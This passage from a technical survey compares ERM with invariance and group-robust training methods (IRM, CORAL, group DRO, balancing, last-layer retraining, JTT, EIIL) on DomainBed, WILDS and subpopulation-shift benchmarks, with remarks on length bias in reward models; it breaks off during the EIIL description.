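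For each algorithm and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a network with each. They trained on 80% of the data from every visible domain and kept the rest for choosing among the 20. They repeated the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks. Repeating the search as well as the training matters because a method can outperform others just by drawing better hyperparameters.

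When networks were chosen by accuracy on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% across the seven datasets, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Most of the shortfall for IRM and group DRO comes from DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On the other datasets they were usually within about a point of ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded the study to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks for the version published in 2021. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. However, ERM's lead over earlier published results had shrunk to 0.3 points. It averaged 81.9% across the four datasets with published results to compare, against 81.6% for the best competitor on each. On PACS it scored 85.5%, below the 87.8% of a newer specialized method.

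The design also makes a near-tie with ERM more likely. Many of the algorithms reduce to ERM when their penalty weight is set to zero. If the search tends to select small weights, the result is little evidence of what a strong penalty would do.

### Three ways to choose a network

DomainBed reports every result under three selection rules, each with its own assumption about the hidden domain.

*Training-domain validation* pools held-out data from the visible domains and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. This makes sense if the hidden domain resembles the visible ones.

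In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, researchers train one network per visible domain for each combination of hyperparameters, leaving that domain out of training and testing on it. They then use the combination with the best average test result to train a final network on all the visible domains. This method assumes that visible and hidden domains come from a common source, as does the theorem of Dwork and colleagues.

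*Oracle selection* uses held-out data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each hyperparameter combination on this data only once, at the end of training, to keep the search from fitting the test data.

The first version's results show how much the rule matters:

| | Colored MNIST: training-domain | Colored MNIST: leave-one-out | Colored MNIST: oracle | All seven: training-domain | All seven: leave-one-out | All seven: oracle |
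|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM matches ERM under training-domain validation and beats it by almost twelve points under oracle selection. When the hidden domain is the one where color reverses, color predicts the labels better than shape does in the visible domains, so networks that ignore color score worse in validation and are not selected. IRM's 70.2% accuracy under oracle selection shows that it can learn something close to the shape rule with the right hyperparameters, but nothing in the training data would lead a developer to choose them.

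Leave-one-domain-out validation does even worse here. Colored MNIST has three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and IRM needs at least two.

IRM's small lead in the overall oracle average also depends on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its oracle average is 1.8 points below ERM's. Still, Colored MNIST is the dataset most like a length-biased reward model, because a cue that works during training later becomes misleading. The result suggests that an invariance penalty can help in that situation if the developer has some information about the shift to use in tuning it.

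### Shifts from real applications, and newer comparisons

The baseline results on WILDS, whose shifts come from real applications, follow the same pattern as DomainBed's. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, count nine problems on which those results compare ERM with CORAL. ERM did better on unseen domains in seven of them. But CORAL lost less accuracy between familiar and unseen domains, also in seven of the nine, so it made performance more even across domains, mostly without improving it on the new ones.

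Two large comparisons from 2026 extend the evidence beyond images. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained networks to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from three-second recordings of a phone's motion sensors. The hidden domain was either an entire dataset, with its own users, phones and recording procedures, or a position on the body, such as the shin or upper arm. They crossed four network architectures with thirteen training objectives, five ways of setting the initial weights and four architectural variants, for 410,400 runs in all. The objectives included group DRO, V-REx and CORAL, but not IRM.

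Plain ERM averaged about 68% on new datasets and 48% on new body positions. With the rest of the pipeline fixed, none of the twelve alternatives was significantly better under either shift, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. Across all hyperparameters searched, only 40% of group DRO runs and 34% of V-REx runs beat plain ERM.

Combinations did better, with the best gaining 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 points on new body positions. The best one for new datasets combined a module that adapts the network's filters to each input with a version of ERM that includes weight averaging. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the hidden domains, so these top gains are probably somewhat inflated. Model selection also reduced accuracy by more than most objectives raised it. Among the ten best combinations that changed the objective, the initial weights and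 the architecture together, choosing when to stop training by accuracy on the visible domains captured 53% of the gain available on new datasets and 26% on new body positions.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods, including ERM, on data that combine sources such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 transfer tasks from six datasets in action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. They tried each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, and chose among these settings by training-domain validation.

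They conclude that specialized methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates some other gains. The best method reached 78.2% against ERM's 69.9% in motor diagnosis, and 64.9% against 59.8% on kitchen videos with sound. It is hard to know which method to use, though, because MBCD, the best method on those kitchen videos, came last in motor diagnosis, slightly below ERM.

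The benchmark did not include IRM or group DRO. Of the methods it included, JAT is the closest to the invariance methods. It trains features so that a second network cannot use them to tell the domains apart. JAT's mean accuracy was higher than ERM's in all ten multi-source comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This is better evidence for invariance than the DomainBed results, in which DANN, a method built on the same idea, scored 66.4% and ERM scored 67.0%. However, JAT also applies the idea separately to each type of input, and its advantage over ERM may come from that.

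### Do the penalties damage ordinary learning?

Sener and Koltun explain the WILDS results by splitting the error on a new domain into two parts:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{train}} + (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{train}})$$

A penalty for differences between domains may shrink the second part, the generalization gap. But if the penalty also makes the task harder to learn, the first part grows, and the total can be higher than with ERM. The paper calls the increase in the first part excess risk.

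In a task of predicting molecular properties, ERM's average precision (out of 100) was 27.8 on familiar types of molecule and 27.2 on new types. CORAL's was 18.4 and 17.9. CORAL's score fell slightly less on new types, by 0.5 points compared with 0.6 for ERM, but it was more than nine points lower than ERM's on both.

To test the explanation, Sener and Koltun built an optimizer that limits how far the penalty can move each update from the ordinary gradient. At step $t$, the optimizer looks for the update that most reduces the penalty while differing from the ordinary gradient by at most $D/\sqrt{t}$, where $D$ is a constant. The limit tightens as training goes on, so the last updates are close to those of ERM. The method is slow because it needs a separate gradient for each domain. Sener and Koltun gave all methods the same training time.

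Standard CORAL beat ERM on one of seven WILDS tasks. With the new optimizer, it beat ERM on six by the paper's count, but on only five by the reported scores, which put ERM ahead by 0.1 on product reviews. Some of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On DomainBed, the new optimizer raised V-REx's average from 65.6% to 67.7%, above ERM's 66.6%. More than half of that gain came from DomainNet, the dataset on which IRM and group DRO had lost the most.

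But excess risk can't explain every result. On tumor slides from a new hospital, CORAL scored 59.5% and ERM scored 70.3%, even though CORAL had done slightly better on slides from the training hospitals. The new optimizer raised CORAL's score on the new hospital to 75.2% but barely changed its accuracy on the training hospitals, so poor learning of the training data can't explain the original low score.

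In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) separate the causes of error on unseen domains. They first measure the error on the training domains. Next they freeze the network's features and fit the best possible final classifier for the test domains, to see whether the features still contain what the task needs. They then fit one classifier to the training and test domains together, to see whether a shared rule exists. Any remaining error comes from the original classifier's failure to find that rule.

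The largest source of error changed with the method, the dataset, the penalty strength and the training length. On the tumor slides, making features more alike across hospitals made them less useful at new hospitals. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms learned features that looked alike across the training domains but not in the test domain.

Colored MNIST also shows the limit of Sener and Koltun's remedy. A model that ignores color there must accept a higher training error, which their optimizer is designed to prevent. V-REx scored 51.8% with the standard optimizer and 52.7% with theirs. They acknowledge that the approach suits only problems where one model can do well on both seen and unseen domains. Reward modeling would not meet that condition if length predicted the preferred answer in the training comparisons beyond what quality explains.

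### Has pretraining already supplied the gain?

Except on the MNIST datasets, every network in DomainBed started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Such a network may already have features that work in the hidden domain, which would leave little for a special objective to improve. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this possibility with evidence that, in many common settings, relying more on the pretrained weights and less on the training data raised accuracy on the test domain.

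Pretraining can matter far more than the choice of objective, but only if it covers the shift. In one dataset from Dong and colleagues, humans, animals and cartoon characters perform actions. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, scored 91.1% on it without any training on the domains seen in training by the other methods, the best of which used video and sound and reached 71.0%. On kitchen videos, however, the best pretrained model scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

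Napoli and Borin still found that no training objective did significantly better than the rest when the networks started from random weights, so pretraining does not fully explain the lack of a winner.

DomainBed does not show how much of ERM's strength came from data augmentation, because it gave every method the same augmentation on natural images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features, so a network trained on randomly recolored pictures can't depend much on color. If the developer happens to randomize the misleading feature, ERM becomes invariant to it without any penalty term. DomainBed used no augmentation on the MNIST datasets, and the methods tied there too under training-domain validation. This is weak evidence that ERM's strength doesn't depend on augmentation, since scores on Rotated MNIST were already near 98% and the tie on Colored MNIST reflects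 the selection rule.

### Are there too few domains?

Most DomainBed datasets have between three and six domains, far fewer than many of the theorems on IRM require. The specialized objectives might do better with more domains. WILDS provides a rough test, because the seven tasks that Sener and Koltun used range from 5 domains to about 120,000. Standard CORAL beat ERM on only one of them. Having many domains is evidently not enough by itself, though thousands of similar domains may still have little of the diversity the theory requires.

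Dong and colleagues also trained on single domains, so their results can be used to compare training on one domain with training on two. On kitchen videos with sound, ERM averaged 51.3% when trained on one kitchen and 59.8% when trained on two. The best specialized method averaged 57.0% and 64.9%, which put it 5.7 points ahead of ERM with one kitchen and 5.1 points ahead with two. Adding the second kitchen improved both methods by more than switching from ERM to the specialized method did, although some of that benefit may come simply from having more data.

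None of the three explanations covers all the results. Excess risk has the most direct experimental support, but it applies least when a model can do better on the training data by using the wrong feature, which is the most important case for alignment.

### Averaging several models

Combining networks has beaten ERM more consistently than changing the loss has. Ensembling trains several networks and averages their predictions. Weight averaging instead averages their parameters, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one trained with ERM. This works when the networks start from the same pretrained weights and their parameters stay fairly close together.

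Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, compared these approaches on DomainBed's five natural-image datasets. For the ensemble and for DiWA, a weight-averaging method, they combined 18 networks from the hyperparameter search. They also tested Mixout, which imitates an ensemble within one training run by randomly switching a share of the weights back to their pretrained values at each step. In their version the share was 80% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 90% for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. Average accuracy on hidden domains was as follows:

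| Method | Networks trained | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| CORAL | 1 | 67.3 | not tested |
| Ensemble | 18 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Weight averaging (DiWA) | 18 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| High-rate Mixout | 1 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

The gains over ERM are modest, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, but the ensemble beat ERM on every dataset with both architectures. Mixout's gains were less consistent. With ResNet-50, most of its advantage came from Terra Incognita, where it scored 58.4% against ERM's 52.6%, and it was slightly below ERM on two of the other four datasets. However, Mixout needs only about 0.7 times as much training computation as ERM. The ensemble and DiWA need 18 times as much as ERM, although a developer who has already run a hyperparameter search will have the 18 networks.

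Not every form of averaging helps. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP on one DomainNet style and tests it on others. The original CLIP scored 70.1%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 61.5%. Averaging the weights along a single training run gave 61.6%, while averaging five separately trained networks recovered part of the loss, reaching 65.0%. Only methods that changed the pretrained weights less, such as a modified Mixout at 72.6%, scored higher than the original CLIP. On wildlife photographs, where the original CLIP did poorly, fine-tuning was essential, and averaging five networks raised the score on new cameras only from 36.4 to 37.6.

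The usual analysis of averaging explains both its reliability and its limits. For $M$ networks trained in the same way, the expected error on new data is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

plus a term that grows as the networks' weights move apart. With 18 networks, the variance term falls to one eighteenth of its size. Averaging therefore removes mistakes that differ from one network to the next. The bias stays the same, and the covariance term keeps most of the errors that the networks share. If 18 reward models have all learned to prefer longer answers, their average will prefer them too.

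A small language experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, the language model BERT with ordinary fine-tuning reached 63.6% accuracy on the demographic group where it was least accurate. Averaging five fine-tuned models gave 62.5%.

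## Worst-group accuracy when the groups are labeled

Averaging several networks does not remove the errors they all share. A developer who knows which feature causes these errors can address them more directly by labeling that feature in the training data and training on the groups it defines. Tests of this approach mostly use subpopulation shift, where some groups are very rare in training. Group DRO was designed for this kind of shift, not for the unseen domains of DomainBed, where it did no better than ERM.

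In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three datasets that later became standard. Waterbirds places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities' faces, and 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Second sentences with words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The rarest group is the 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. Later studies often add CivilComments, where comments that mention a demographic group are toxic about twice as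 often as other comments.

### The group DRO algorithm

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are zero or more and add up to 1. The two sides are equal, since no mixture of the groups can have a higher loss than the worst one, but the right-hand side is easier to use in training because its weights can change gradually. Each training step first multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size $\eta_q$, then normalizes the weights, and finally takes a weighted gradient step:

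$$q'_g = q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}, \qquad q_g \leftarrow \frac{q'_g}{\sum_h q'_h}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and $\eta_q = 1$. The exponentials are about 1.105 and 2.460, so the new weights are

$$\frac{1.105}{3.565} \approx 0.31 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2.460}{3.565} \approx 0.69$$

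The next gradient step weights the second group about 2.2 times as heavily as the first. If the losses stay the same, another update raises the second group's weight to 0.83. The weight keeps growing until that group's loss is no longer the higher one. ERM instead weights each group by its share of the data, so a group with 1% of the data has a weight of 0.01 however badly the model does on it.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually, and they prove that with convex losses its error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Training with their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. *Breaking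 Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive to a network's starting weights and to noisy examples from small groups, so its method keeps the group weights equal at first.

### Why a perfect fit defeats the objective

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the sentences. With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. Test accuracy (in percent) was as follows, with averages that reflect the group proportions in training:

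| Dataset | Regularization | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
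| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Once a model fits every training example, the worst-group objective stops having an effect, just as the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties do. The losses are close to zero in every group, so the exponentials in the weight update are all close to 1 and the group weights barely change. The model can reach this point by classifying most birds by their background and memorizing the few exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land.

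A strong penalty on the size of the parameters prevents the perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The model then had to make some training errors, and the objective affected which groups they fell in. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. Early stopping works similarly, by ending training before the model has memorized the exceptions. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

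Comparing methods within one row of the table exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because regularization lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. It lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

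Even with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower at test than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for group size, the tuned version of group DRO adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds about 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images), so small groups get more weight than their training losses alone would give them. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

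*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects a broad class of reweighting methods. In a linear model with squared error, each gradient step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever weights the examples have. If the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way from a given starting point fits all the data. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO may therefore take different paths, but they end at the same parameters if they start from the same point and reach zero training error.

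Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that regularization makes a difference only if it lowers training performance significantly. Their proofs apply to idealized networks trained indefinitely, which may be why group DRO led ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds even with standard regularization.

### Balancing the data instead

A developer can use group labels without a worst-case objective by balancing the groups during training, regardless of the model's loss on each one. *Group subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then applies ERM. *Group reweighting* keeps all the data but samples from every group equally often.

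Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with group DRO under equal tuning. They gave each method 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a labeled validation set. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

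| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

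ERM does far better here than in the original experiments. On CelebA it reaches 79.7%, compared with 47.8% after Sagawa and colleagues' tuning. A likely reason is the wider hyperparameter search, which also covered learning rates and batch sizes. Much of group DRO's original lead on the image datasets therefore came from a weak baseline.

Among the three methods that train with group labels, the only statistically significant difference is group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling averages 82.2% worst-group accuracy, and group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%. Subsampling reaches this accuracy with very little data, keeping 224 images on Waterbirds (56 from each of four groups) and about 3% of the training set on CelebA. Each pass through the data takes 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 39 for group DRO.

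Subsampling also depends much less on regularization than group DRO or group reweighting does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting. Zhai and colleagues' argument explains the difference. A model that fits all the data perfectly ends up much the same whatever the weights, but discarding examples changes which data it has to fit.

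MultiNLI is different because its misleading feature is rare. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features for most of its predictions. Subsampling removes the correlation by discarding about 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that losing this much data hurts accuracy more than removing the correlation helps, while group DRO's gradual weights can correct a mild correlation with less harm. Sagawa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with reweighting, which scored 64.8% on MultiNLI's worst group, below ERM's 66.4%.

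Letting the weights depend on the losses also has a theoretical justification. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when losses are convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as the worst-case objective. When losses are non-convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example problem where the worst-case solution has a maximum loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a maximum loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, a developer generally can't calculate them without first solving the worst-case problem.

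### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have poor worst-group accuracy because it never learned the right feature or because it gives that feature too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which was true by removing the misleading feature, the background, from the test images. An ERM network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the same kinds of birds against plain gray backgrounds. Another network, whose training images always paired bird and background in the usual way, got 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the gray ones. Both networks could recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight when there was one.

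The method they propose, deep feature reweighting (DFR), corrects only this weighting. A developer trains a network with ERM, freezes all of it except the final layer, and discards that layer. They then fit a new one by logistic regression on held-out data that contain equally many examples of each group. Kirichenko and colleagues fit it ten times on different balanced samples and average the results. The only hyperparameter is the strength of the regularization. DFR needs group labels on the small held-out set but not on the training set. Worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses, was:

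| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Two methods can reach comparable scores with different features, so Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also retrained the last layer of group DRO networks. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across all the datasets they tested, retraining reduced the group-robust methods' advantage to at most one or two points. Architecture and pretraining affected the quality of the features more than group-robust training did. With a newer pretrained network, ERM followed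 by DFR reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on the digit alone and misclassified every image in the worst group. Retraining the last layer still allowed them to classify the bottom half correctly if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the networks learned usable features for all three kinds of picture.

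*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes toward the last layer, and that retraining on features selected from all layers significantly improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining only the last layer also doesn't always change behavior as much as full training does. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary image network on pictures without their natural textures. When shape and texture indicated different answers, the share of decisions that matched the shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such pictures.

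In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Earlier reports had found that it helped even when the held-out data were just as unbalanced, which would suggest that retraining has some benefit apart from the balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues varied the balance of both datasets independently, from minority groups 5% as large as the majority groups to groups of equal size. On CivilComments, a retrained last layer did about as well as an ERM network trained on all the data at the held-out set's balance. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, because the best balance there includes more majority-group examples. That supports Idrissi and colleagues' view that equal balancing overcorrects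 on this dataset.

### Newer methods

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a network's ERM features but replaces its last layer with an ensemble. Each member learns one point, or prototype, per class and classifies an example by its distance from these points. The members train one after another on different random samples of held-out data, and a penalty discourages them from using similar prototypes. Worst-group accuracy improved as the ensemble grew to about 15 members. An ensemble of ordinary linear layers did about as well as DFR, so the prototypes contributed something beyond averaging.

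With group labels on the held-out data, the ensemble scored 94.1% on Waterbirds, 90.3% on CelebA and 70.8% on CivilComments, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 70.0% for group DRO in the same comparison. On MultiNLI, the ensemble scored 75.3% and group DRO scored 77.7%. The ensemble's small lead on the first three datasets may be partly due to its underlying network, which To and colleagues trained for longer and with stronger augmentation than their standard version.

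*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights individual examples by how well they match a reference distribution. The method uses group labels only in validation, yet it matches or outperforms several methods that use them for the whole training set. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that larger models generally have better worst-group accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning when the pretraining is suitable and the classes are balanced.

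At least one comparison favors group DRO over last-layer retraining. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected models more than DFR, a last-layer retraining method, though it took longer to converge. Both had the same number of minority examples, but group DRO could also use the rest of the training set. Group DRO usually improved models less than RR-ClArC and CFKD, two methods that rely on explanations of a model's predictions. On one synthetic dataset, the model misclassified nearly all minority examples before correction. Group DRO raised its accuracy on them to about half but lowered its accuracy on the majority groups somewhat.

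### Fine-tuned language models

The text results above come from BERT, a small model from 2018 used here as a classifier. Evidence on generative models is more limited and addresses a different question. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them and updated the groups as the model improved. Group DRO gave more weight to groups with persistently high loss.

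Compared with standard GRPO, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight by a relative 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%. The labels take no manual work here, because a program can check the answers. But the groups are based on how hard the problems are, not on whether a misleading feature fails, so the gains are evidence about capability rather than about whether intended behavior generalizes.

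*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) adds misleading features to fine-tuning data. On one instruction-following task, raising the level of spurious correlation from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy after DPO from 40.1% to 37.1%, averaged over three Llama models. The study tested no group-robust method, so its results don't show whether group labels would solve the problem.

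### How much comes from the labels

In Idrissi and colleagues' results, group DRO beats ERM by an average of 7.0 points over the four datasets. Group subsampling, which uses the same labels with an ordinary loss, beats ERM by 5.3 points. Group DRO's 1.7-point lead over subsampling comes from MultiNLI, since subsampling is slightly ahead on average across the other three datasets.

The labels are worth more than the 5.3 points, because ERM also used them in validation to choose its settings and stopping point. To and colleagues ran their ensemble with and without group labels for balancing the held-out data, which gives a second estimate. The labels added 5.7 points on CelebA, 4.4 on MultiNLI and 1.9 on CivilComments. They added nothing on Waterbirds, whose validation set is already better balanced than its training set.

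Even on MultiNLI, where group DRO beats the better of the two balancing methods by 8.4 points, the worst-case objective accounts for only part of the gain. DFR comes within 3 points of group DRO using ERM features and a balanced held-out set. The objective seems to help mainly by finding a suitable degree of rebalancing when equal group sizes would be too much, and it can do so only while the model still makes errors in training.

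Group labels are easy to obtain for a reward model that favors long answers, because a program can compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Reward models usually end in a linear layer that turns features into a score. A developer could retrain that layer on balanced comparisons to find out whether the model has learned to recognize quality but gives length too much weight. Sycophancy takes more work to label, because someone has to judge whether each answer agrees with the user and whether it should.

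## Inferring the groups when nobody has labeled them

Developers can't label a misleading feature they haven't noticed. Environment inference uses an algorithm to split the training data into groups, which developers can then use for group DRO or an invariance method. The algorithm usually has only the inputs and their labels, so it has to infer which examples contradict a shortcut. Most methods infer this from the mistakes of an ordinary model.

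### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes directly. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited time, then collect the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
2. Train another model on all the data, counting each example in $E$ as $\lambda$ examples.

The final model therefore minimizes

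$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

The first stage has to end early because a network that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

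Liu and colleagues calculated that JTT closed 75% of the average gap between ERM and group DRO without group labels in the training set. However, their ERM baseline was weak. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM better, and it came within two points of JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA.

JTT also needs group labels for validation. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small labeled set can be enough, though someone still has to know which feature to label. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with 119 labeled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

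### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search for groups between which a model's predictions are least invariant. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradient penalty as large as possible.
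3. Train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

The second step solves

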